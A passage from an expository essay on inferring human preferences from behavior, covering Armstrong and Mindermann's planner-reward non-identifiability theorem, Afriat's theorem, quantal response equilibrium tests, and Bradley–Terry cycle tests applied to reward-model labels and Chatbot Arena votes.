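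Such a language is obviously rigged, but nobody has found a general definition of a natural one. Müller tried to give each computer a probability, reasoning that unnatural computers are hard for others to imitate, but proved that no such probabilities exist for the set of all computers. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that instead requiring short translations to and from a reference computer only moves the problem to the choice of reference computer.

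Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable language using only four ways to convert one compatible pair into another. Three of them run the planner on the reward to get the policy, then build one of the degenerate pairs from it. The fourth negates both planner and reward. A language is *$c$-reasonable* if none of these conversions lengthens the shortest program by more than $c$ bits, and *reasonable* if $c$ seems intuitively low. This is a mild requirement. In most programming languages, for example, the greedy planner is a loop that remembers the best action so far.

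**Proposition 7.** In a $c$-reasonable language, each of the three degenerate pairs is at most $c$ bits longer than the simplest pair compatible with the policy.

The proof converts the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, into each of the degenerate pairs. If the simplest pair's shortest program has 10 million bits and $c$ is 1,000, each degenerate pair needs at most 10,001,000 bits. The complicated part of any account of a person is whatever produces all their behavior, and a degenerate pair, like any other pair, has to encode that only once.

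**Proposition 8.** In a $c$-reasonable language, if $(p, R)$ is compatible with the policy, then so is $(-p, -R)$, and their complexities differ by at most $c$ bits.

A person who minimizes $-R$ does exactly what a person who maximizes $R$ does, because the two minus signs cancel. In dataset A, the shopper may be choosing the best bundle she can afford according to the utility $U$, or the worst according to $-U$, and the second account is only two minus signs longer than the first.

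A bound of "at most $c$ bits" still allows large differences in probability. People usually turn Occam's razor into probabilities by halving the probability for each additional bit. If the sensible pair were 20 bits shorter than a degenerate one, it would start out about a million times as probable, yet both would still count as near the minimum when $c$ is 1,000. Proposition 7 therefore shows only that the sensible pair can't be shorter than the degenerate pairs by more than $c$ bits. To conclude that Occam's razor counts against the sensible pair, we would also need to know that the sensible pair is longer. Proposition 8 allows a small difference too, but a few bits that may favor $R$ in one language and $-R$ in another are a poor reason to believe that a person wants what she chooses.

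Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't penalize the pair with a reward of zero, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the other two pairs can run almost as fast, if the planner can read the program that computes the reward and detect that it contains the policy. Otherwise, the greedy planner must run the policy once for every available action to find out which one earns the point. Requiring a simple reward or a simple planner doesn't help either, because zero is as simple as a reward can be and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be.

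Some people suggested that the planner and reward should be about equally complex, which would rule out all three pairs. But we could still meet that requirement by dividing the states in two with a simple rule, and saying that the shopper ignores her reward on weekdays and greedily follows $R_\pi$ at weekends. Machine learning researchers use a looser form of Occam's razor called regularization, which penalizes complicated models during training. The proof covers only Kolmogorov complexity, but in a note added to Armstrong's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes the result as suggestive evidence that regularization would fail too.

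### Is the sensible account really more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair *reasonable* if it agrees with human judgments about when people are being rational. I call this a sensible pair, to avoid confusion with reasonable languages. They conjecture that its complexity is well above the minimum. Their arguments for this are qualitative, because a precise definition of a sensible pair would already come close to solving the problem.

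They first argue that sensible accounts are very detailed. In one well-known experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of a person would need to include the size of this effect, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it differs between people. It would need similar detail for hundreds of other biases.

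They also argue that much of this detail isn't in the policy, because people who see the same behavior judge it differently. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. In a study of choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of questions in a survey can change what people say they value. Any particular sensible account would therefore contain information about the people judging as well as the person being judged. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behavior to values and have not found one.

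Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, objected that none of this establishes the conjecture. Suppose the shortest program that produces a person's behavior stores her true reward and runs her true planner on it. A degenerate pair has to contain her policy, and the shortest way to write that policy would be the true pair. Each degenerate pair would then be the true pair plus extra code, so a search that started with the shortest programs would find the true pair first. This is consistent with Proposition 7. The sensible pair may be very complicated, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but the conjecture depends on whether it is more complicated than the shortest program for the behavior.

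Armstrong replied that a sensible pair implies both the person's behavior and how far each action falls short of the best one in every situation, which amounts to an enormous and irregular table of her biases. The degenerate pairs imply almost no such information, because with a reward of zero or $R_\pi$ the person never falls short, and with $-R_\pi$ she falls short by the same amount at every step. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* summarizes this by saying that biases and preferences together contain more information than behavior does. So the sensible pair must be longer, unless some short procedure can compute the table of biases from the policy. Nobody has found such a procedure, which Armstrong took as evidence that none exists.

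Kokotajlo thought this assumed the point in dispute, because if the shortest program for the behavior already contains the true planner and reward, the table of biases would add almost no length. Armstrong granted that this was possible but thought it needed support.

I think Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture is unproved, and that the long search for a method is weak evidence for it. A short program can take extremely long to run, and no general procedure can find the shortest program for an object, so people could easily have missed a short route from behavior to values. But his alternative also requires the shortest description of a human brain to divide neatly into one reward and one planner, which is unlikely. Kokotajlo expected it to have many components, and people to disagree about which of them an AI should serve and which it should improve on. If so, Occam's razor might select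 the right program and still not determine the reward.

His other objection was that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws acting on initial conditions, much as planners act on rewards. One degenerate physical theory has no initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Any theory also has an equivalent version in which two negations cancel out. If such alternatives showed that Occam's razor fails for human values, they should also show that it fails in physics, where it works well.

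Armstrong's answer was that physicists want to predict events, so theories that make the same predictions serve them equally well. For example, if we called electrons positive and protons negative, and changed the equations to match, no experiment would come out differently. The twin account of the shopper also makes the same predictions about her, but an assistant that adopted it would try to give her the worst fruit it could find. Predicting all of a person's behavior would complete a physicist's work, but the assistant would still have to decide what to aim for.

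Kokotajlo pointed out that scientists also have to answer questions about what would have happened under other conditions. The law that lists all events can't answer them, because its list is the same whatever the conditions were. That is a fair point, but physicists can run many experiments from different initial conditions and observe how the same laws apply. Nobody can give the shopper a different reward while keeping her planner the same, so we only see what her planner does with the one reward she has.

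The sign-flip argument therefore still holds after the comparison with physics. Occam's razor cannot be used to choose between such twins in either field, but the choice matters only for values. The argument also holds if the conjecture about complexity is false, because Proposition 8 requires no claim about how complicated human biases are.

### Normative assumptions

The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that people must share normative assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Examples are the assumptions that people rarely want the opposite of what they choose and that nobody wants to miss a train for its own sake.

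A few obvious assumptions rule out many explanations of a person's choices. One reader of Armstrong's post described picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. If we assume that he didn't want to be stabbed, this one choice rules out the theory that he always does the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad reward is easy to reject, but he expected many others that are simpler than the right one to remain. He thought that anyone who added enough examples to leave only the right reward would in effect have written it by hand.

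Plausible assumptions can also be false. For example, an AI might assume that people do better by their own rewards than they would by acting at random. If human actions are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, the AI would infer that people want that future.

Some normative assumptions concern what goes on inside a person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one hand can beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She can call, which leads to a showdown, or fold. She may want his money, or she may want to seduce him and flatter him by letting him win big. In this situation the two rewards are exact opposites.

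Alice calls. If she judged by the cards, she expected to win, so she wants the money. If she judged by Bob's manner, she expected to lose, so she wants Bob. The two cases produce the same action through different steps, and someone who could read those steps in her brain might be able to tell what she wants. They would have to assume that a given pattern of brain activity is an estimate of her chance of winning, since brain activity isn't labelled with what it represents.

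Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions will be enough, with data supplying the rest. Armstrong later suggested that it might almost be enough to point an AI that already understands human concepts to a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat the findings as roughly true.

More recent work tends to restrict the planner in one specific way and prove what follows. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume that a person may choose badly at first but improves. In one version her average regret shrinks toward zero, and in the other she approaches the standard noisy planner. They prove guarantees for several methods of inferring her reward and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The constant planner from Theorem 1 does not satisfy either assumption in general, because it never responds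 to the reward.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers people whose existing beliefs distort how they take in new evidence. Observation alone can't identify this confirmation bias, but a series of interventions in which nothing they do earns a reward can. The experimenter still has to assume that the reward really is zero, which may be false if some people enjoy having their beliefs confirmed.

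## Why data can refute the first result and not the second

Data can refute the model that Afriat's theorem describes, in which a shopper maximizes one unchanging utility, and dataset B does refute it. Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 allows every planner, so it excludes no behavior. Both theorems are proved, so no data could refute the theorems themselves.

### The two theorems side by side

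| | Afriat's theorem | Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Fixed: buy one of the best affordable bundles | Free: any function from rewards to policies |
| Reward | Free, but it cannot change with prices or between trips, and some nearby bundle must always be better | Free: any number from −1 to 1 for each state and action |
| Data | A finite list of purchases with their prices | The whole policy, including situations that never arise |
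| "For all" and "there exists" | For every list of purchases, there exists a utility that fits if and only if the list satisfies GARP | For every policy and every reward, there exists a planner that fits |
| What would contradict the model | A cycle of revealed preference with a strict step | Nothing |
| Effect of more data | More chances to fail, and fewer utilities that fit | None |
| Subject of the conclusion | Whether a planner is testable | Whether the reward is identified |

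Much of the difference comes from the row with the quantifiers. In Theorem 1 the planner comes last, so we can choose it after seeing both the policy and the reward. If we have to name the planner in advance, it may be unable to produce the policy we then observe. A planner's *image* is the set of policies it can produce across all rewards, and observing a policy outside that set refutes the planner. A planner that ignores the reward has only one policy in its image. The greedy planner's image contains every policy, because for any policy there is a reward that gives a point for exactly the actions that policy takes. Afriat's theorem shows that the image of the utility-maximizing shopper is the set of purchase lists that satisfy GARP.

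Both theorems can therefore be true of the same shopper. A utility that counts only bananas does not fit dataset A under Afriat's planner, because on the second trip she could have afforded 3 kilos of bananas but bought 1. The same utility does fit under a planner that buys those two bundles whatever the reward. For dataset B, no utility that Afriat's theorem allows fits under his planner, but every utility fits under some other planner.

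Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that a model can be testable without being identified, and vice versa. Afriat's model is testable, but many utilities fit dataset A. With only two items, the Bradley–Terry model is identified but not testable. If people prefer one item 70 percent of the time, its reward must be higher by about 0.85, but the model would have fitted any other percentage strictly between 0 and 100 just as well.

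### Perfect choices at changing prices

Afriat's shopper and the greedy planner both choose perfectly, but only Afriat's shopper can fail a test. This is because her utility cannot depend on prices. Suppose we drop that restriction and give her the utility

$$U(y; \mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{p} \cdot y,$$

where $y$ is any bundle and $\mathbf{p}$ is the list of prices on that trip. She now likes a bundle exactly as much as it costs. On the first trip in dataset B she spent 9, and nothing she could afford cost more than 9, so she chose one of the best bundles available. The same holds for the second trip, and for any other purchase, because the budget in Afriat's theorem is simply what the shopper spent. At any given prices, this utility is also continuous, concave and strictly increasing. It has all the properties in the theorem's fourth statement except that it changes with prices.

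With this utility, every bundle that uses up the budget ties for best, but other price-dependent utilities fit her choices without ties. Suppose that at the first trip's prices she wants four kilos of apples with every kilo of bananas, and at the second trip's prices she wants the reverse. Her utilities are then $\min(a/4,\, b)$ and $\min(a,\, b/4)$. If she has 9 to spend on each trip, the bundle she bought each time in dataset B is the single best one she could afford. By the 1970s economists knew that price-dependent utility can fit any data unless something else restricts it.

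So Afriat's test needs to assume both that the shopper chooses perfectly and that prices limit what she can buy without changing how much she likes each good. The second assumption is an exclusion restriction.

Assuming that tastes do not depend on prices seems safe for fruit but less so for watches. *Prices in the utility function and demand monotonicity* (Barucci and Gazzola, 2014) mentions the Veblen effect, in which people want something more because it is expensive. *Theory of Consumer Behavior When Prices Enter the Utility Function* (Kalman, 1968) generalizes the standard equation for how demand responds to prices. The general equation reduces to the standard one when tastes do not depend on prices.

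A theory can also let utility depend on prices in a limited way and remain testable. In Deb, Kitamura and colleagues' *Revealed Price Preference*, the consumer weighs the bundle against the total she spends on it, because money she keeps is useful for other things. If her purchase would have been cheaper at some other prices, she must prefer those prices, since she could have bought the same bundle for less. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, a utility of this kind fits the data if and only if these preferences over prices contain no cycle in which at least one preference is strict. Dataset B fails this test too, because each purchase cost 9 and would have cost 6 at the other trip's prices, so she would have to prefer each set of prices to the other.

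This test can disagree with GARP, however. Suppose both prices on the first trip in dataset B were twice as high. The data would still violate GARP, because GARP compares costs only within a trip. Multiplying all the prices on one trip by the same number doesn't affect it, as *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, points out. But the second purchase, which cost 9, would have cost 12 at the first trip's prices, so she would no longer reveal a preference for those prices, and the cycle would disappear. Whether her choices count as consistent depends on how we allow prices to affect what she wants.

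### What counts as the same option

Letting utility depend on prices means treating a kilo of apples at a price of 1 and a kilo at a price of 2 as different goods. If we describe options in enough detail, nobody faces the same option twice, so nobody can be inconsistent.

Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) illustrates this with a polite dinner guest who takes an apple if two are left in the basket but takes nothing if only one is left. Her behavior looks odd if we describe it as a choice between an apple and nothing, because a second apple should not make her want the first. It makes sense if she likes apples but does not want to take the last one. Sen concluded that we cannot judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or values.

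The philosopher John Broome asked how far such redescriptions may go. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), a man called Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Maurice can escape the cycle by saying that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is different from staying at home when he could have climbed a mountain. But if people can draw any distinction they like, the rule against cycles excludes nothing. Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

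Before testing anyone's choices, somebody has to decide what it is rational to care about. That decision is a normative assumption, and Afriat's test needs one even though the test fixes the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann's rewards can score the same option differently in every state, so even a perfect planner can fit any behavior with some choice of reward. Economists usually make rationality testable by requiring the same scores to apply in more than one situation.

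We also lose the test if we allow a person several rankings of the same options. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, proved that with $n$ options, $n-1$ rankings can explain any pattern of choices from menus. We can set aside one option that the person doesn't pick from the full menu and, for each other option, make a ranking that puts that option first and the set-aside option second. If the person picks one of the other options from a menu, that option's ranking explains the choice. If she picks the set-aside option, the menu isn't the full one, so another option must be missing, and the missing option's ranking explains the choice. They also showed that when there are many options, almost all patterns need the full $n-1$ rankings, so finding that a few rankings are enough is still informative.

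### Seeing a planner at only one reward

A planner specifies what a person would do under every possible reward, including rewards she doesn't have. The commuter's planner specifies what she would do if she cared most about the train and what she would do if she cared most about time at home. An observer who knows her whole policy knows the planner's output for only one reward, and doesn't know which reward that is.

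Suppose there are ten possible rewards and ten possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward, so there are $10^{10}$ possible planners. Even if the observer knew the commuter's true reward, her behavior would determine only one of the ten assignments, and $10^9$ planners would still fit.

Watching a person in changing environments reveals more of her policy but not what she would do with a different reward. Economists can trace how demand responds to prices because they can see prices change. To trace a planner, they would need to see people's rewards and change them. Paying people for particular outcomes comes close to this. The economists Kőszegi and Rabin look for choices in which the person's aim is already clear. An observer can also combine data from people who want different things, but only by assuming that those people share a planner.

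### A model of noisy play that fits everything

Economists have also found that some of their own models fit any behavior, including one of how people play games. In a *normal-form game*, each player picks an action without knowing the others' choices, and a table gives everyone's payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium, every player plays a best response to the others. Real players often don't, so McKelvey and Palfrey proposed *quantal response equilibrium* in 1995. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe it as replacing sharp best responses with smoothed ones.

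In this model, a random error disturbs each player's estimate of each action's payoff, and the player takes the action that looks best as a result. The players are in equilibrium if their expectations about each other match how they play. The usual assumption about the errors gives the standard noisy planner of inverse reinforcement learning. This version fitted laboratory data so well that some economists wanted it to replace Nash equilibrium as the benchmark for other theories.

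Haile and colleagues asked how much a good fit proves. They proved that in any finite normal-form game, any behavior that gives every action positive probability is a quantal response equilibrium for some set of errors that average zero and are independent across actions.

Here is a simplified version of their construction for two actions. Suppose that, given how the opponent plays, action 2's average payoff is 1 higher than action 1's, but the player takes action 1 nine times in ten. Suppose also that the player judges action 2's payoff correctly but misjudges action 1's by $+1.5$ with probability 0.9 and by $-13.5$ with probability 0.1. These errors average zero. Nine times in ten, action 1 looks better by 0.5 and the player takes it. The rest of the time, it looks worse by 14.5. So a player whose errors are unbiased can choose the worse action 90 percent of the time.

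To match another percentage, we set the chance of a positive error to that percentage and adjust the negative error until the average error is zero. We can repeat this construction for every other player. The players' expectations about each other are automatically correct because we calculated the expected payoffs from how everyone actually plays.

Requiring the errors on both actions to have the same distribution does not help if the errors can be correlated. Suppose the error on action 2 is uniformly distributed between $-10$ and $10$. The error on action 1 equals that error plus 2, minus 20 if the sum is above 10, so it has the same distribution. The error on action 1 is larger by 2, which is enough to outweigh the payoff difference of 1, unless the error on action 2 is above 8. That happens 10 percent of the time, so the player again takes the worse action 90 percent of the time.

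As in Theorem 1, we can take any payoffs and almost any behavior and find a planner that connects them. Haile and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about identification, that we could learn nothing about unknown payoffs from behavior in a single game.

But these planners are much more sensible than one that ignores the reward. The players try to maximize their payoffs and make unbiased errors. If an action's payoff rose while its errors stayed the same, the players would never become less likely to take it. The proof also covers a single person choosing alone, which makes it relevant to demonstrations and comparison labels. We can't learn what people want from one repeated choice just by assuming that they are roughly rational, with random errors that average out.

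### Assumptions that restore a test

Haile and colleagues wanted researchers to state the extra assumptions that make quantal response equilibrium testable, and did not take their theorem as an objection to the model. One such assumption is that the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping them between actions does not change their joint distribution. An action with a higher expected payoff must then be more common, so the player who takes the worse action 90 percent of the time would refute the model. The standard noisy planner is even stricter, but how much it excludes depends on the game. In one game with three actions, it allows almost any division between two of them, provided that a particular one is at least as common as the other.

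Researchers can also compare different games if they assume *invariance*, meaning that the distribution of errors stays the same when payoffs change. Suppose the payoff of action 1 rises by 2, making it the better action by 1. Under invariance, the player must take it at least 90 percent of the time. If the frequency falls to 80 percent, some distribution of errors fits each game separately, but no single distribution fits both. Invariance plays the same role here as fixed tastes do in Afriat's theorem.

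Invariance could easily be false. People may take more care when more is at stake, and some experiments that Haile and colleagues cite suggest that the errors needed to fit the data change with the size of the payoffs or with experience. If the experimenter removes actions instead of changing payoffs, a weaker assumption is enough, namely that removing one action does not make any of the others less likely. But opponents may react to the removal, so this works only in certain games, such as those in which the player moves first and the opponent sees the move before responding.

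Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned invariance into a statistical test. For one player, let $r^m$ be the list of expected payoffs from each action in game $m$, and let $\pi^m$ be the list of probabilities with which the player takes them. Let $V(r)$ be the average, over all possible errors, of the highest payoff plus error. This function is convex, and its slope with respect to an action's payoff is the probability of taking that action. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so

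$$V(r^{m+1}) \ge V(r^m) + \pi^m \cdot (r^{m+1} - r^m).$$

Now add up these inequalities around a cycle of games that ends where it began. The values of $V$ cancel, leaving

$$\sum_m \pi^m \cdot (r^{m+1} - r^m) \le 0.$$

This condition is *cyclic monotonicity*. For two games, it means the probabilities must shift, on balance, toward actions whose payoffs have risen. The reasoning resembles Afriat's, which also uses tangents of a function that is fixed across observations and checks for contradictions around cycles. Without invariance, $V$ could differ from game to game and would not cancel.

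Melo and colleagues tried the test on 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, who played card-matching games with three cards per player. The four games differed only in the row player's payoffs, and the cycles among them gave 40 inequalities to check. When the researchers pooled all the students, they rejected quantal response equilibrium. Their measure of total violation was 68.2, and the cutoff for rejection at the 5 percent level was 30.0. All the violation came from students in the row player's role. When they tested each student separately, they rejected the model for only 29 of the 96.

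The pooled test assumes that all the students have the same distribution of errors, so the model may have failed it only because people differ. The individual results look better for the model but are much weaker evidence. In two of the three sessions, students met only two of the four games, and nobody played any game more than 20 times. The simulations in which the test detected every violator had at least 250 rounds of each game.

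Even a clear rejection would leave some doubt about what had failed, because the test also assumes that players care only about how much money they expect to win, that their errors do not change between games, and that the data come from one equilibrium. Melo and colleagues checked a common form of risk aversion and found that it made little difference in these games.

Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, relaxed the assumption about money. Their model allows each player any bounded, continuous and increasing utility for money and almost any distribution of errors, provided that neither changes between games. If the payoffs vary enough, the data can contradict this model, and can also identify both the utility and the distribution of errors. They tested the model in an experiment with matching pennies, a game in which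 one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they don't. They rejected the flexible model for 30 percent of participants, compared with 70 percent under the usual stricter assumptions.

In their simulations, a test that assumed the wrong utility or the wrong errors could reject quantal response equilibrium more than 90 percent of the time, even when the simulated players followed it. The test's designers intended a false alarm rate of 5 percent. A researcher who saw only that test would wrongly conclude that the players weren't responding to their payoffs.

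Hoelzemann and colleagues also found that participants chose the action at the top of the screen more often than the payoffs could explain, and they classify this as a systematic error. The same choices would fit participants who slightly enjoy picking the top action. Calling this an error assumes that people don't care where an action appears on a screen. Few people would dispute that assumption, but it doesn't come from the choices.

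## Testing human feedback for consistency before fitting a reward

Economists often test choices for consistency before fitting a utility to them. Grześkiewicz (2025), in *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes*, first checks a shopper's purchases against GARP, adjusts the data if they fail, and then trains a neural network to represent the shopper's utility. According to Xing, people who train reward models fit the Bradley–Terry model whether or not the labels are consistent with it. They can't apply GARP directly, because a rater comparing two answers faces no prices or budget. But the Bradley–Terry model has its own test, which also looks for cycles.

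### Log odds around a cycle

Let $\ell_{AB}$ be the log odds that raters prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$. The Bradley–Terry model sets this equal to $r(A) - r(B)$, so for three answers

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = [r(A) - r(B)] + [r(B) - r(C)] + [r(C) - r(A)] = 0.$$

In a Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their rewards. Around any cycle of comparisons, these log odds sum to zero because each reward is added once and subtracted once. If the raters' log odds don't sum to zero around even one cycle, no Bradley–Terry reward reproduces their choice probabilities.

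Suppose raters prefer $A$ to $B$ 73 percent of the time, and $B$ to $C$ 73 percent of the time. Both log odds are about 1, so the log odds of preferring $A$ to $C$ must be about 2, which means raters prefer $A$ to $C$ about 88 percent of the time. If they do so only 80 percent of the time, no rewards fit all three percentages.

Xing proves that the condition is also sufficient. To construct the reward, we set one answer's reward to 0 and find each other answer's reward by adding up the log odds along any chain of comparisons that connects the two. If two chains gave different totals, going out along one and back along the other would make a cycle with a nonzero sum, which the condition rules out. If comparisons connect all the answers, the reward is unique up to an added constant.

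In the 80 percent example, the majorities agree that $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$. An ordinal test like GARP, which uses only which option is better and not by how much, would find nothing wrong. The cycle condition is much stricter because it also uses the sizes of the majorities. Labels whose majorities form a cycle always violate it, since three positive log odds can't add up to zero. But labels that satisfy the cycle condition determine every difference in reward, whereas many utilities with different rankings fit dataset A.

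The condition can fail only if the comparisons contain a cycle. With $n$ answers linked by $m$ compared pairs, there are $m - n + 1$ independent cycles to check. If a dataset has only two answers to each prompt, and the model can score each answer freely, there are no cycles, so the labels can't violate the condition.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Xing gives one reason why labels might fail. In this model, the log odds of preferring answer $i$ to answer $j$ are

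$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(R_i - R_j).$$

Here $R$ is the reward the rater would assign after taking in everything relevant. The nonnegative multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ is the attention the pair receives. The default $\eta_{ij}$ covers tendencies unrelated to that reward, such as picking whichever answer comes first.

The formula comes from the economic theory of *rational inattention*, in which people decide how closely to look by weighing the benefit of a better decision against the cost of getting information. If that cost is proportional to the amount of information, then under the best strategy the log odds equal a default plus the payoff difference divided by the cost per unit. Raters therefore respond less to differences that are harder to check. Xing uses this theory to motivate the model but doesn't use it to derive the average label probabilities that a researcher observes.

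Equal attention to every pair does no harm if there are no defaults, because it multiplies all the rewards by the same number. Unequal attention usually breaks the cycle condition. Xing's example has three answers, $A$, $B$ and $C$, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The table uses a version in which raters see the difference between $B$ and $C$ much more easily than the other differences. This could happen if $C$ is the same essay as $B$ with a glaring mistake added, while $A$ is a better essay that takes a different approach.

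| Comparison | True difference in reward | Attention | Log odds | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

In each pair, most raters prefer the better answer, but the log odds around the cycle add up to $0.4 + 2.0 - 0.4 = 2.0$. If raters see each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.98 for $A$, 1.11 for $B$ and 0 for $C$. This ranks $B$ first, although $A$ is the best answer and most raters prefer it to $B$.

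This happens because the fitted rewards match the total number of comparisons each answer wins. If raters compare each pair 100 times, $A$ wins 60 times against each of the others, for a total of 120. $B$ wins only 40 times against $A$ but 88 times against $C$, for a total of 128. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would produce the same wrong ranking. But if half of the comparisons were between $A$ and $B$, the fit would put $A$ first. So when the cycle condition fails, the learned ranking can depend on which pairs the researcher chose to show people.

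### Reward, attention and defaults

A natural response is to fit Xing's model instead and estimate attention and defaults along with the rewards. Xing proves that labels alone can't separate the three. Take any rewards $v$ and any nonnegative attention multipliers, and set each default to

$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j).$$

Substituting this into the model exactly reproduces the observed log odds. Suppose we assign the three answers in the table rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reverse of the truth, and set all attention multipliers to 1. The model still fits the labels if raters have defaults of 1.4 toward $A$ over $B$, 2.4 toward $A$ over $C$, and 3.0 toward $B$ over $C$.

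As in Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1, any reward fits because we choose the rest of the planner after seeing the behavior. If we set attention to zero, the defaults alone produce the labels, which gives us Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores the reward. But Xing's result needs a much smaller family of planners. Raters in this model never respond to a reward difference in the wrong direction, and their defaults are an ordinary kind of bias. Letting each pair have its own default is enough to make the reward unidentifiable.

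If raters have no defaults, attention can shrink or stretch a difference in reward but not reverse it, so the answer that wins a majority must have the higher reward. The labels in the table then imply that $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$. They don't show by how much, since rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit as well as 2, 1 and 0 with suitable multipliers. Data can refute this restricted model, because a cycle of majorities would require each answer in the cycle to have a higher reward than the next, which is impossible. The result is an ordinal test much like GARP, but it depends on the assumption that raters have no defaults, which the labels can't confirm.

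Some defaults pass even the strict test. If raters pay equal attention to every pair but give each answer a bonus for being concise, the bonuses cancel around every cycle, just as rewards do. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, and the fitted reward is the rescaled true reward plus the bonus. If the labels pass, a researcher can therefore summarize them with one score per answer, but can't assume that the score leaves out habits the raters would reject on reflection.

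### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the cycle condition to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. The data contained 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31 percent of the comparisons, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. Xing then used the largest group of models connected by these pairs, which had 32 models, 74 pairs, 15,001 votes and 43 independent cycles.

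Estimated log odds almost never add up to exactly zero around a cycle, so the test has to allow for chance. Xing split the observed log odds into a part that some set of rewards can reproduce and a remainder, the cyclic part, which made up 4.2 percent of the total, measured by weighted sums of squares. Xing then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which satisfies the cycle condition by construction, and used it to simulate 2,000 sets of votes with the same number of votes on each pair as in the original data. The cyclic share averaged 2.5 percent in these simulations and exceeded 3.5 percent only one time in twenty. It reached the observed 4.2 percent with probability 0.008.

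The votes probably violate the Bradley–Terry model, but only slightly. A vote between two models can carry at most one bit of information, and using the best-fitting rewards instead of the actual vote shares loses about 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after a correction for noise. This loss hardly matters for predicting votes. The result also depends on how ties are counted. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raises the p-value to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the misfit is no longer significant if pairs with fewer votes are also included.

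Xing acknowledges that the votes are consistent with limited attention but do not establish it as the cause of the cycles. The cyclic share was largest for coding prompts, at 8.1 percent against 4.5 percent expected from noise, and Xing suggests this is because code is hard to evaluate. But that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088), and mathematical prompts, whose answers can also take effort to check, showed no excess.

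Pooling different people could produce the same pattern. Suppose a third of raters give $A$, $B$ and $C$ rewards of 6, 3 and 0, another third give those rewards to $B$, $C$ and $A$, and the rest to $C$, $A$ and $B$. Each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Yet 64 percent of the pooled votes prefer $A$ to $B$, 64 percent prefer $B$ to $C$, and 64 percent prefer $C$ to $A$, even though no rater has cyclic preferences or fails to pay attention. Pooling prompts can also produce this pattern if one model is better at code, another at poetry and a third at arithmetic.

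The condition can fail even when all raters have the same reward. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time. With rewards of 6, 3 and 0, such raters would prefer $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ 91 percent of the time, and $A$ to $C$ 95 percent of the time. The first two log odds add up to about 4.6, but the third is only 2.9. Xing describes the Chatbot Arena result as a rejection of every scalar score. This is too strong, because a single score with a different error model might still fit. Ruling out a single score more generally would need a cycle of majorities, which is impossible whenever the higher-scoring option wins more often.

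### How finely a reward model distinguishes answers

Xing's test treats each AI model as one item, however varied its answers. Reward models used in training score individual answers. They usually turn a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and calculate the score from that list, so two answers with the same embedding must get the same score.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how the choice of embedding affects a reward model's fit when raters disagree. They assume that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with a personal reward, and that the reward model is fitted to the pooled votes. Its *excess loss* is how much worse it predicts those votes than the true pooled probabilities would. They prove that this loss is the sum of two parts. The embedding loss comes from averaging over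 answers that have the same embedding. The agreement cost arises when no single score can match the averages that remain.

In their example, raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, each two-thirds of the time. Answer 1 has only the first of two features, answer 2 has only the second, and answer 3 has both. An embedding that records only the first feature can't separate answers 1 and 3, so the model has to predict an even split between them. An embedding with both features separates all three answers, but no score fits these preferences, because the log odds around the cycle add up to $3 \log 2$, or about 2.1, instead of zero.

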